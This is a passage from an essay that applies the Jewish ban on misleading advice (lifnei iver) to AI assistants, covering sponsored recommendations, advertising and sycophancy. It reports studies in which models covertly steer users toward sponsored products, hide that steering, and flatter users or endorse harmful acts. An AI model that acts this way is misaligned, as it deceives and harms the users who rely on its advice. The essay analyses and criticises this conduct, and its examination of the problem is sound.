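*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 people. Each participant chose an e-book to receive from a large catalogue, using either a traditional search engine or a chat assistant running on one of five leading models. Without telling the participants, the researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be "sponsored" and promoted them in various ways.

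People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when they used the search engine and 61.2% of the time when they used the chat assistants. If promotion had no effect, about 20% of choices would have been sponsored books by chance, so the assistants had a large effect, while placement in search results had very little. The vast majority of participants didn't notice any steering. When the researchers told the model to conceal the steering, detection accuracy dropped below 10%.

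The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were presumably about as good as the others. The experiment therefore measures how much an assistant can sway people's choices, but not how much they lose as a result. A free e-book also matters much less than a pension, and people might be more careful with their own money. Still, the detection result counts against OpenAI's theory that competition will discipline deployers, because customers can't leave a company over steering they don't notice.

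*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) studies the behaviour of models rather than customers. It repeats four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with a larger set of twelve models, then tests a defence, which is to add a request for a table to the user's message. The request was about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long and removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model. Perhaps a model is less likely to favour an expensive product when the cheaper one is in the next row.

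The defence failed where the sponsored product was harmful. *Just Ask for a Table* calls this the exception that matters for policy, since neither educating users nor comparison sites would solve it. The replication also found three implementation problems that the original paper's description had left open, although its main estimate for GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, was within four percentage points of the original. Small choices in the set-up evidently affect results in this kind of work, so exact rates are less reliable than the general finding that models can follow a sponsor's instruction against the user's interests.

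In the working paper *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze compared what American visitors spent at real shops after clicking on different kinds of ad, including the labelled ads in ChatGPT. The Polish article *Reklama w ChatGPT daje sklepom w USA o 64 proc. mniej przychodu* reports that a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 on average, against $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. It also reports that 73 of the 87 advertisers who bought both kinds of ad sold nothing through ChatGPT.

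The paper is still going through peer review. The shops chose whether to advertise, and a single advertiser accounts for two-thirds of the ChatGPT purchases, so the averages could easily change with a different set of shops. The figures also aren't directly comparable with those from the e-book experiment, where the choice cost nothing. But if ads below the answer sell poorly and recommendations inside it work very well, an advertising business has an obvious reason to move towards recommendations.

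### Judging each route by the prohibition

No published ruling seems to apply *lifnei iver* to advertising in AI assistants, so anyone judging the question has to reason from older cases. Advice violates the ban when the user can't judge the matter himself, the advice doesn't suit him, and the adviser knows this. The fullest version of the ban also requires that the adviser hide an interest.

A hidden instruction to give worse advice is the clearest case. Suppose the company behind the expensive fund in the broker example pays a deployer to have his assistant recommend that fund to people saving for retirement. The deployer knows that the user is as blind as the broker's client was. He has done what the broker did, and using a model to do it shouldn't excuse him, since he wrote the instruction and the model only carried it out. The company that paid for the instruction is at least as deeply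 involved. Whether a developer shares the blame for supplying a model that obeys such instructions depends on the rules about helping other people do wrong.

Suppose the hidden instruction names the cheap fund, and that fund suits the person asking. A human adviser who believed in the fund would comply with the law on the narrower view, but not on Friedman's.

But even on the narrower view, the deployer's position is weaker than the human adviser's. An adviser thinks about a particular client, while a deployer writes one instruction in advance for every user. If a million people ask for a fund and the sponsored one suits 700,000 of them, the other 300,000 get bad advice. The deployer doesn't know who they are but can easily know that they exist, so he can't claim he honestly believed the fund was right for each of them. An instruction to mention the sponsor's fund only when it is the best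 choice for the user would be much easier to defend, though a sponsor might not pay much for it.

A labelled ad below an independent answer looks permissible. It resembles the honest advertisement in the Aish column, whose readers haven't asked the seller for advice. But a ChatGPT user has asked a question and received an answer that, according to OpenAI, nobody paid for. He might take an ad directly under that answer for an endorsement, particularly since a model introduces it, so the clarity of the label matters. The risk grows with the stakes. Financial services accounted for 2% of American spending on ChatGPT ads in April 2026 and 13% in September, according to Sensor Tower figures cited in the Polish article, so more of these ads now come from the broker's line of business.

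Sponsored agents are harder to justify, because the user talks to them. Labelling a chat agent as a mattress company's may not excuse it, since the furniture seller whom Levine found guilty was also open about whose side he was on. A customer who asks the agent which mattress would suit his bad back is asking for advice. By Levine's reasoning, the business then owes him an answer that suits him, at least from among the things it sells. It needn't send him to a competitor unasked, but it shouldn't steer him to the $3,000 model when the $800 one would do.

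A deployer's responsibility for paid placement in search results depends largely on what he knows. If he sells the placements himself, he is in the same position as someone who writes a hidden instruction. If he only uses a search service whose rankings other people have bought, he may not know that anything is wrong with a given answer. But if he presents the results as impartial without finding out how the service ranks them, he is like the adviser who hasn't checked but talks as though he had.

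Bias from training raises the same difficulty more sharply. A developer who deliberately trains a model to push his own products on people they don't suit meets every condition. One who does so by accident lacks the knowledge that the *Chinukh*'s definition seems to require, but he can't rely on this for long, because he can test for the pattern that Tamari's broker suspected in himself. He can ask the model thousands of questions to which a rival's product is the right answer and count how often the model names it. If he leaves a bias in place after the results show it, he does so by choice.

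### How far disclosure helps

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* proposes that whenever payment materially affects what a system recommends, users should be able to tell sponsored influence from the rest of the answer. Such disclosure is a natural remedy, and it was all Aish asked for in the case of the estate agent and his lawyer friend. But relying on it here has two problems.

Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can make the advice more biased. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had some participants estimate the value of coins in a jar on the advice of others who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Those paid for high estimates suggested higher values, and higher still when the estimators knew about the arrangement.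 The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they ended up worse off than if nobody had told them. Cain and his colleagues suggest that disclosure made advisers feel freer to exaggerate, since the estimators had been warned, and also gave them a reason to exaggerate, to offset the expected discount.

Labeling advice "Sponsored" may make the people who write a language model's instructions feel released from an obligation, though it presumably doesn't have that effect on the model itself. A deployer whose lawyers have approved the label may be more comfortable asking for a harder sell than one who has to keep the arrangement secret. This is a guess based on how human advisers behave, since no experiment described above tests it.

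The other problem concerns the person advised, and the evidence on it is newer. In the e-book experiments, explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the assistants' influence on what people chose. Salvi and colleagues conclude that existing transparency measures may be insufficient. A non-significant result doesn't prove that labels have no effect, and a different label might do better. A label reading "a cheaper equivalent is available" would give the user a fact he could use, whereas "Sponsored" leaves him to work out how much the payment has distorted the advice.

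In Tamari's terms, the label removes only the user's blindness to the adviser's interest. A comparison table partly removes blindness to the effects of the advice, which may be why asking for one worked in *Just Ask for a Table*, but the user has to think of asking for it.

Disclosure can't be a complete defence under the prohibition, since the advice must still suit the person. Some proposals for regulating AI advertising come closer to that standard. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* suggests regular independent audits, strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and those that work on alignment (making the model behave as intended), and an outright ban on paid influence over answers. Audits matter for labelled ads too, because the case for such ads depends on a separation that outsiders can't see.

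### The argument from free access

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it funds access for people who can't or won't pay. Benji Shomair, who runs the company's advertising business, told an industry audience that its mission "actually requires [us] to build an ad business", because far more people will use ChatGPT than will ever buy a subscription. The Decoder cites an estimate from early 2025 that about 5% of users were paying. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), by August 2026 the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year and helping to fund a free tier for a service with more than a billion weekly users. Anthropic relies on subscriptions and business contracts and also offers a free version, but it acknowledges that its choice has drawbacks and that other companies might reasonably choose differently.

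Critics of advertising tend to give this argument too little weight. Someone with no money for a lawyer or a financial adviser may get useful help from a free assistant, and seeing a labelled ad for meal kits is a small burden in return. *Lifnei iver* does not forbid earning money from people who come for advice, and users who notice and understand the label are not deceived about who paid for the ad.

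But the argument only justifies ads that stay out of the answer. Maimonides' rule doesn't distinguish between paying and non-paying clients, so a free user is owed suitable advice as much as a subscriber is. If advertisers' payments began to affect answers on the ad-supported plans, this would mainly harm people who couldn't afford an ad-free plan. That is close to Shai Held's worry about losing sight of the powerless person in the verse.

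Anthropic doubts that ads and answers will stay separate. It argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets, and that even separate ads give a company a reason to keep users engaged for longer than is good for them. Anthropic is a competitor, and so far OpenAI has publicly kept to its principle that ads stay out of answers. But OpenAI also says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT, and weak sales from its current ads give it a reason to do so soon. Jewish law traditionally handles this kind of temptation by forbidding something harmless that easily leads to something harmful. No rabbinic authority appears to have made such a rule for advertising in AI assistants, but a company could adopt one voluntarily, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

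## AI advice that tells users what they want to hear

An assistant can give biased advice even when no advertiser has paid for it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. It comes mostly from how developers train models, but users also contribute to it.

### How models learn to agree

Once a model can write fluently, developers usually train it further on people's opinions of its answers. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well with the second model. If these people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree without being told to.

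Developers have known for years that AI assistants tell users what they want to hear. *AI's Honey Trap* (Mishra, 2024) describes research by Anthropic in which assistants adjusted their answers to fit users' beliefs, repeated users' errors and, when challenged, admitted to mistakes they hadn't made.

Fortune (2026) compares sycophancy with hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods. Few people want false information from an assistant, but many enjoy hearing that they did nothing wrong. A company can therefore expect complaints about hallucinations, but sycophancy may bring customers back.

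Assistants that remember their users may be more likely to tell them what they want to hear. Mint's *The twin devils that continue to plague AI*, an opinion column, reports a 2026 finding from MIT that models agree more with users they have more information about. In one model, a stored profile of the user increased agreeable behaviour by 45%. That figure is second-hand and comes from a single model, so it should be read with caution.

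Sycophancy in chatbots became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. A BBC headline called the updated ChatGPT "dangerously" sycophantic.

### Eleven models and two thousand Reddit posts

The most thorough study of the problem is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, March 2026). It measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen.

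The researchers used three sets of prompts. The first had 3,027 general requests for personal advice. The second had 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The third set had 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature on a document.

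The models sided with the Reddit authors in 51% of cases and endorsed the harmful acts in 47%. In one post, which The Decoder describes, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the author that he wasn't in the wrong, praised his intention to clean up and found fault with the park.

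The study's best-known result is that models affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did. The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, averaged over the general questions and the Reddit posts. On the general questions, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. If the models' rate was 48 points higher, as the paper's chart implies, they endorsed it about 87% of the time.

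These rates cover only answers that clearly took a side, which for the typical model was 885 of the 3,027 general answers. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the remaining answers in other ways. For the Reddit posts, according to their 2025 preprint, they told each model to give a verdict with no explanation, which isn't how people normally use an assistant. The forum's users could also be wrong, though the results held up when the researchers used other people's judgments instead.

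The tests ran from March to August 2025 on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Companies have since replaced these models, and nobody seems to have published results from the same tests on their 2026 successors. So the rates are good evidence that training can produce sycophancy on this scale, but not good evidence of how sycophantic today's assistants are.

### What flattery did to the people who received it

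Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post that the forum's users had condemned but GPT-4o's answer had endorsed. They read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum's users. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds.

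Afterwards the participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends by apologizing, doing something to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. The table compares those who received flattering answers with those who received critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
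| Imagined dispute, with an answer said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Their own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, the drop in willingness to make amends was modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale, but it followed a single conversation about a real event. Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote to the other person in it. Of those who had read a critical answer, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

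Neither the tone nor the supposed author changed these effects. Participants trusted an answer less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Telling users they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them.

The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared a flattering assistant with a critical one. In the live chat, the researchers instructed the critical assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done, so it presumably told some participants who had behaved well that they hadn't. The results show how far apart the two assistants can push people, but not how much of the gap comes from the flattery. The researchers considered using a neutral assistant, but found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

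*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response in *Science*, slightly overstates the findings when it says the experiments establish a causal link between how developers align models and what people later do. In the imagined disputes, the flattering answers were GPT-4o's own, and in the live chat, the researchers instructed the model to flatter. They didn't compare models that developers had trained differently, and they mostly measured what people intended to do.

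Participants rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more likely to say they would use the assistant again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to fix the problem, and that training on users' ratings has probably made it worse.

### Rabbi Elazar and the missing objections

The day after the study came out, The Times of Israel published *The Rabbi Elazar Problem* (2026), a Jewish reading of the study by Ben Newman, who wrote *AI for Clergy*. The title refers to a story in the Babylonian Talmud (Bava Metzia 84a) about Rabbi Yohanan, the sage who cleared Ulla of encouraging a murderer. Rabbi Yohanan is mourning his study partner Resh Lakish, a former bandit who used to challenge everything he said. The other rabbis try to console him with a new partner, the brilliant Rabbi Elazar ben Pedat. Whenever Rabbi Yohanan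 says something, Rabbi Elazar cites a teaching that supports it.

*כוחה של קושייה* ("The Power of an Objection"), an article on the Israeli news site Kikar, quotes Rabbi Yohanan's complaint that Rabbi Elazar only tells him he is right, which he already knows. Resh Lakish, he says, used to raise twenty-four objections, Rabbi Yohanan would give twenty-four answers, and this made the law clearer. Rabbi Yohanan eventually goes out of his mind with grief and dies.

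The story also connects to the study because Rabbi Yohanan, who misses being contradicted, had himself failed to make amends. Earlier on the same page of the Talmud, the two friends fall out after he brings up Resh Lakish's past as a bandit. Resh Lakish falls ill, and his wife, who is Rabbi Yohanan's sister, begs her brother to relent. He refuses, and Resh Lakish dies.

Newman overstates parts of the study. He writes that models tell people they are right nearly every time, but the models sided with only about half of the Reddit posters. He also wrongly describes the critical assistant in the live chat as "more impartial".

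His comparison is a good warning about the harm agreement can do, but Rabbi Elazar didn't break *lifnei iver*. The teachings he cited were genuine, and Rabbi Yohanan noticed at once that something was missing. Someone who has wronged a friend and is told he did nothing wrong is worse off than Rabbi Yohanan, because the answer is false and he may not suspect it.

The Kikar article recommends asking an assistant to raise objections and look for weak points. This advice is sensible, but like Ben Sira's warning about counsellors, it only helps people who already suspect a problem.

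In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next*, Zohar Atkins, a rabbi and philosopher, says many people are probably "very happy just to be told that they're absolutely right". He suggests that developers build a "Talmudic AI" that would offer a counterargument or several perspectives from the start. Atkins is building his own chatbot, Yochai, to help people engage with Jewish texts.

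His proposal works better for studying texts than for personal advice. A woman who asks whether she was right to leave a violent husband doesn't need twenty-four objections. Maimonides requires advice that fits the person asking, and an assistant that always argues fails to give it, as does one that always agrees.

### Whether flattery is unsuitable advice

Suppose someone has insulted his brother and asks an assistant whether he should apologize. If it tells him he was only being honest, the advice doesn't suit him, since he may lose his brother over it. The commentary that *Science* published with the study, quoted in AI Week's *Sycophantic chatbots, identity, and AI-washing*, describes a slower harm. People learn to live with others through reliable feedback, including being told when they have hurt someone, and they lose that feedback when an assistant tells them what they want to hear.

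Agreeing with a user isn't always a fault, however. Caulfield points out in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful* that information technology often has to take people at their word. An assistant hears one side of a quarrel and can't question the other. If a tenant wants help with a letter about a broken boiler, the assistant should generally assume the boiler is broken.

The Talmud also allows kind words that aren't strictly accurate. In a debate about how to praise a bride (Ketubot 17a), the school of Hillel argues that if a man has bought something poor at the market, one should praise it to him. That man has already made his purchase, but the man who insulted his brother still has a decision to make, and the assistant's answer may determine what he does. This suggests asking, as a rough test, whether the user will act on the praise.

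It is easier to show that users are blind to the flattery. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated the flattering and critical assistants as equally objective. One reason may be that models' replies seldom state outright that the user is right. When someone asked about pretending to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model's reply called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

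Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that models flatter them but don't realize that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. In Tamari's terms, they are blind to the effects of the advice even if they know something about the adviser. They may also be blind in the way Maimonides described, because they want to have been right.

The company also has an interest in the answer, since it gains when users come back, whether it sells subscriptions or advertising.

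### Whether the developer knows enough

Knowledge is the condition that is difficult to apply to a sycophantic assistant. In the Sifra's example, a particular adviser knows that robbers are waiting, whereas no person chose the assistant's answer or even saw it before the user did.

On a narrow reading, the ban covers only deliberate deception. The Sifra's advisers mislead people on purpose, and its remark that the matter is "given over to the heart" implies that the adviser privately knows better. SciELO's *Sycophancy in AI* describes sycophancy as a side effect of training, not a conscious choice. A developer who wanted his model to give good advice, but got one that flatters users, has made a bad product. He might owe his customers compensation, as the coin expert does, but on this reading he hasn't broken the ban, because he didn't set out to mislead anyone.

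Remarks by Rabbi Aharon Harel, who heads the Moriah Yeshiva, lend this reading some support. In Israel National News' *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch*, he says that he is afraid of making a mistake whenever someone asks him a question of Jewish law, and that even an AI that no longer invents sources will lack reverence for Heaven. Leviticus 19:14 relies on the same reverence to restrain an adviser whom nobody can check. If the model has none, the verse can only apply to the people who made it, who are absent when it answers.

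A practical argument also supports the narrow reading. The author of a medical handbook knows that some reader will misapply it and come to harm. If this knowledge alone broke the prohibition, nobody could publish advice.

But a developer who has measured sycophancy knows more than the author does, including which way the errors tend to go and roughly what kind of user they affect. He also profits from the errors and can reduce them. Cheng's team made models less sycophantic, and found that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

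Sabbath law offers an analogy from outside lifnei iver, though nobody appears to have applied it to sycophancy. Rabbi Shimon permits an act that might have a forbidden result if the person doesn't intend that result, but according to the Talmud (Shabbat 75a), even he forbids the act when the result is certain. The standard example is someone who cuts off a chicken's head and says he didn't mean to kill it. Medieval authorities dispute whether the act is still forbidden when the person doesn't benefit from the result. No single conversation is certain to end in harmful flattery, but releasing a very sycophantic model to millions of people is certain to produce a great deal of it. Since flattered users come back, the developer can't easily claim that he doesn't benefit.

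*Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality*, a 2025 commentary by three psychiatrists in *Psychiatric Times*, argues that developers put engagement first and programmed their chatbots to validate people constantly. If that were true, there would be little doubt that the companies knew their chatbots would flatter users. But the commentary cites no internal evidence of such a plan, and OpenAI did withdraw the GPT-4o update.

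That withdrawal shows that a company can act once it recognizes the problem, but it didn't remove sycophancy from ChatGPT's models. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the faulty update, and it already sided with people the forum had condemned.

The wider reading is more persuasive when a developer finds that his model has a strong tendency to flatter and could reasonably reduce it, but leaves it alone because users like it. He can't claim, in the *Chinukh*'s terms, that he believes the advice to be right. The narrow reading is more persuasive when a developer tests for the tendency, reduces it as far as he can and warns users about what remains. His model will still mislead some people, as any honest adviser will.

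A developer who never tests for sycophancy is harder to judge. He could have pleaded ignorance before anyone had measured it, but that excuse is much weaker now that the researchers have published their data and methods. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a company releases a model. Such tests would also record what the developer knew at the time, so outsiders wouldn't have to rely on his word.

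## What counts as a wrong when the user chooses it

Someone who trusts a flattering answer doesn't know that the advice is bad, but the second half of *lifnei iver*, the ban on enabling wrongdoing, concerns people who know what they are doing. When a host pours wine for a nazirite, both men know that it is wine and that the nazirite has vowed not to drink it. Samet points out in an essay for Yeshivat Har Etzion that nobody is misled in this case, which makes it hard to see why a verse about the blind should apply.

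### Blindness through desire

Maimonides' answer was that the sinner "does not see the path of truth, because of the desires of his heart", in the translation on Sefaria. According to Mishnah Yomit, a study guide to the Mishnah, Maimonides explains elsewhere that the verse is meant to stop people from pushing such a person further away. So the helper makes it easier for someone who is already blind to keep going the wrong way.

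Samet finds support for this in the Torah's wording, which twice describes bribes as blinding the eyes of the wise. A judge who takes a bribe still knows the law, but he now wants one side to win and weighs the evidence in that side's favor. Similarly, a man who has resolved to stop drinking still knows on Friday evening everything he knew on Monday, but he gives it less weight and decides that one glass won't matter.

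A professional fraudster is harder to describe as blind. He may plan calmly for months and not care about the rule he is breaking. To call him blind, you have to believe that nobody who saw the right path clearly would leave it. Plato attributes that view to Socrates, and Aristotle thought it plainly contradicted the facts. Under Maimonides' law, a helper may not assist the fraudster, whoever was right. Blindness explains why the verse extends to people who sin knowingly, but the ban applies even if the helper hasn't established that the person is blind.

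### The objection from paternalism

An adviser could easily abuse the idea that wanting the wrong thing makes a person blind. He could call anyone blind who wants something he disapproves of, and treat their insistence that they have thought it over as further evidence of blindness.

John Stuart Mill set a different standard in *On Liberty* (1859). He imagines a man about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, they may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, they should tell him so and let him decide. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think. By that standard, the traveller whose adviser sends him towards robbers deserves protection, but the nazirite should get a reminder at most.

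One reply is that *lifnei iver* restricts only the helper. A person who refuses to pour wine for a nazirite is deciding only what he himself will do, and the ban doesn't entitle him to knock the cup out of the nazirite's hand. Halakha has a separate duty to keep people away from sin, which Michael Abraham distinguishes from this ban in *On Causing a Secular Jew to Sin*. Mill's complaint applies much more directly to that duty.

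This reply works well for neighbours but less well for AI companies. A nazirite whose neighbour refuses him can ask another neighbour. If a handful of companies supply most of the world's assistants and all refuse the same request, together they come close to preventing the act, even though each has only declined to help.

It is also unclear whether the ban exists for the sinner's benefit. Abraham, an Israeli rabbi, collects evidence on both sides. Some authorities allowed people to cause a wicked man to sin, which suggests that the duty is owed to the sinner, who can forfeit it. Others concluded that the duty is partly owed to God, because the ban protects non-Jews, while the Torah's duties between people usually concern "your fellow", a term that doesn't include them. A helper who refuses for God's sake doesn't claim to know what is good for the other person, so he is less open to a charge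 of paternalism. But he will find it harder to justify his refusal to someone who doesn't share his faith.

The nazirite, at least, has little ground for complaint, because he made the rule himself.

### An offence of its own or a share in the wrong

Halakhists also disagree about what the helper is guilty of. Some hold that he commits a separate offence, "leading others to sin", which is the same whatever the sin is. Others hold that he takes part in the sin itself, so someone who helps a thief has in some sense stolen.

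Yeshivat Har Etzion's *You Shall Not Place a Stumbling Block Before the Blind (3)* traces the disagreement to a medieval argument about coal-holders. Jewish law requires a Jew to die rather than commit idolatry, murder or certain sexual offences. The Talmudic sage Rava held that this doesn't apply when a non-Jew forces him to sin purely for the non-Jew's benefit. As proof he cited the Jews of his day, who handed over brass coal-holders for heating pagan temples. The Ba'al HaMa'or, a twelfth-century Provençal scholar, concluded that a Jew needn't die even when a non-Jew forces him to worship an idol for that purpose. Nahmanides, writing in Spain in the following century, rejected the proof. He argued that a Jew who hands over a coal-holder hasn't worshipped anything and has broken only *lifnei iver*.

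Joseph Soloveitchik, a leading twentieth-century American Orthodox thinker, saw a deeper disagreement here. Nahmanides treated helping as a separate, general offence. The Ba'al HaMa'or must have thought that the person who supplies the heater takes part in the idolatry. Otherwise he couldn't have drawn a conclusion about worship from a case about heating. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Lifnei Iver (II)* reads the Ba'al HaMa'or as implying that the duty to die rather than commit the three gravest sins extends to helping others commit them.

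The shared-wrong theory makes the helper's guilt depend on what he helped with, so someone who helps another person break a rabbinic rule has broken only a rabbinic rule. Aharon Lichtenstein, who headed Yeshivat Har Etzion, found this theory compelling because the alternative seems to put helping a thief on the same level as helping a murderer. The two surely differ, but the alternative can allow for that, since a single offence can have degrees, as assault does in most criminal codes. Soloveitchik inferred the theories from one exchange about heaters, so they are a better guide to the logic of the question than to what either medieval author would have said in another case.

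The theories also differ about helpers who aren't bound by the underlying rule. A priest may not marry a divorced woman, but other Jewish men may. The Tosafists, medieval commentators on the Talmud, held that a non-priest who arranges such a betrothal as the priest's agent still breaks *lifnei iver*. The *Peri Megadim*, an eighteenth-century authority known by the title of his book, disagreed and limited the ban to helpers subject to the same prohibition, which makes sense if helping means taking part. His view recalls Gray's suggestion that the early rabbis applied the verse only among people who lived under the same norms. It is hard to reconcile with Rabbi Natan's example, though, since a person who hands wine to a nazirite has usually taken no vow.

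The *Peri Megadim* also holds that a non-Jew who leads someone to sin breaks *lifnei iver*. The *Sedei Hemed*, a nineteenth-century legal encyclopedia, objects that the ban isn't one of the seven Noahide laws. The Har Etzion lecture defends the *Peri Megadim* by arguing that a non-Jew who helps a thief has shared in the theft, which those laws forbid.

Most people who build AI assistants aren't Jewish. The *Sedei Hemed* holds that *lifnei iver* gives them no legal duty, though they might still learn from it. The *Peri Megadim* holds that they must not help with robbery or murder, but may serve wine to a nazirite who wants it, even though he has vowed not to drink it.

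Abraham mentions a further opinion that someone who causes a sin through speech alone doesn't break the ban. He cites it to show that the helper's offence is his own and doesn't simply follow from the sin, but he calls it very puzzling. The opinion would excuse nearly everything a chatbot writes, and it fits badly with the Sifra, where every stumbling block consists of words.

### Whose standard defines the wrong

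In the sabbatical year, Jewish law forbids trade in produce from Jewish-owned land in Israel. Many observant Jews rely on a ruling that lets farmers sell their land to a non-Jew for the year so the restrictions don't apply. Others consider the sale ineffective. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a twentieth-century authority in Jerusalem, asked whether a customer who rejects the ruling may buy vegetables from a shopkeeper who accepts it. By his own standard, the customer would be helping the shopkeeper sin.

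Yeshivat Har Etzion's *You Shall Not Place a Stumbling Block Before the Blind (4)* reports that Auerbach allowed the purchase for two reasons. The shopkeeper would be selling the vegetables anyway, and he was following a ruling that permitted him to. Under the second reason, the shopkeeper's standard decides whether the sale is wrong. The lecture ties the choice of standard to what the Torah forbids. If it forbids causing a sin, one should ask whether the shopkeeper is sinning by his own standard. If it forbids the act of laying a stumbling block, the customer's view of whether he is laying one should count. The customer's view should also count if helping means taking part, because he would be joining in something he believes is wrong.

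In the same lecture, the answer is different for a religious soldier whose secular comrade asks to borrow a radio on the Sabbath. He should generally refuse, and explain politely that lending it would make him a participant in something he considers forbidden. The comrade presumably sees nothing wrong with listening, but he isn't relying on a rabbinic ruling, and Auerbach's leniency seems to cover disagreements within halakha, not disagreements about whether to follow it.

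Abraham goes further and proposes that people for whom the commandments mean nothing can't transgress them, so nobody can cause them to. He starts from Maimonides' ruling that a non-Jew who keeps the seven laws only because he finds them reasonable counts as wise, but not as one of the righteous. Abraham infers that keeping a commandment requires belief in the one who gave it, and argues that, by the same logic, someone without that belief can't break a commandment either.

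The Talmud's discussion of a Jew who grew up knowing nothing of Judaism poses a difficulty for Abraham. Maimonides follows the sages who required this person to bring a sin-offering for each type of sin, which seems to mean that he sinned. Abraham responds that the offering atones for the ignorance, not for the acts, since someone who commits the same sin a hundred times in ignorance brings only one offering. He also cites Moshe Feinstein, who thought that a guest might know that observant Jews bless their food and still not be at fault for eating without a blessing, because the guest doesn't regard the blessing as a real obligation.

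The argument is weakest where it moves from keeping commandments to breaking them. Obeying an order probably requires believing that someone gave it, but breaking a rule seems to require less, since a driver who never saw the speed limit can still exceed it. Abraham replies that such distinctions make sense only among people who accept the system. He admits that his view is novel and uncommon among halakhic authorities, and he holds that people must still prevent an act that would harm someone else. If he is right, the ban on enabling wrongdoing doesn't cover a secular person's ritual offences, but it does cover murder and theft.

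The Noahide laws support the opposite conclusion, because they apply to people whether or not they have agreed to them. Rabbi Natan's rule about the limb from a living animal doesn't depend on whether the non-Jew knows of the prohibition. The Chatam Sofer, an early nineteenth-century authority, even had to explain why Jews could sell eggs to non-Jews, because the Tosafists had thought that eggs counted as part of a living animal and that the Torah permitted them only to Jews. He found a reason to allow the sales, but the non-Jews who bought eggs can't have suspected a problem.

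### What "transgression" could mean to everyone

An assistant whose users hold all kinds of beliefs can't use the rabbis' list of sins. No rabbinic source seems to provide a replacement, but the older cases suggest some possibilities.

A developer could count only what nearly every tradition condemns as wrong, such as murder, theft, fraud and cruelty to children. This list is close to the Noahide laws without the bans on idolatry and blasphemy. He would have to drop those bans so that the assistant didn't refuse to help a worshipper plan a ceremony that someone else considers idolatrous. He could defend the list to almost any user. But people who all condemn murder still disagree about abortion and assisted dying, so the list gives him little guidance on the cases where he most needs it. It also doesn't cover giving wine to a nazirite, who has vowed not to drink it, because few traditions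 condemn drinking wine.

He could instead ask whether the request would harm others or break the law. That test is easier to apply and keeps what Abraham's exception keeps. Halakha also gives weight to the law of the land, as Levine noted, and the Noahide laws require a system of justice. But some governments punish blasphemy, homosexuality or criticism of the ruler, and an assistant that treated every illegal act as a wrong would help enforce those laws. Harm therefore seems the better guide when the two criteria conflict.

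One possible standard, drawn from the nazirite example, is the user's own commitments. Wine is wrong for a nazirite because he vowed not to drink it, and a helper has to respect that vow even if the helper drinks wine himself. This standard largely avoids paternalism because the user sets it. It also gives the same result as Auerbach's ruling on the shopkeeper, and it stops developers from imposing their own scruples on the public. For example, a developer may think that eating meat is wrong, but his assistant can still explain how to roast a chicken.

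To judge a request by the user's own commitments, the assistant has to know what they are, and it shouldn't guess. If a user with a Muslim name asks which wine goes with lamb, the assistant should answer, because the name isn't evidence of his commitments. The assistant also shouldn't help a fraudster just because he feels no guilt and so breaks no commitment of his own.

So a user's commitments can't be the only standard. A sensible standard would treat harm to others as wrong for every user, and would also count breaking a commitment the user has stated. The *Peri Megadim* would reject the second part because the developer isn't bound by the user's resolutions, but Rabbi Natan's ban on giving wine to a nazirite, who has vowed not to drink it, supports it.

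### A gambler who has said he is giving up

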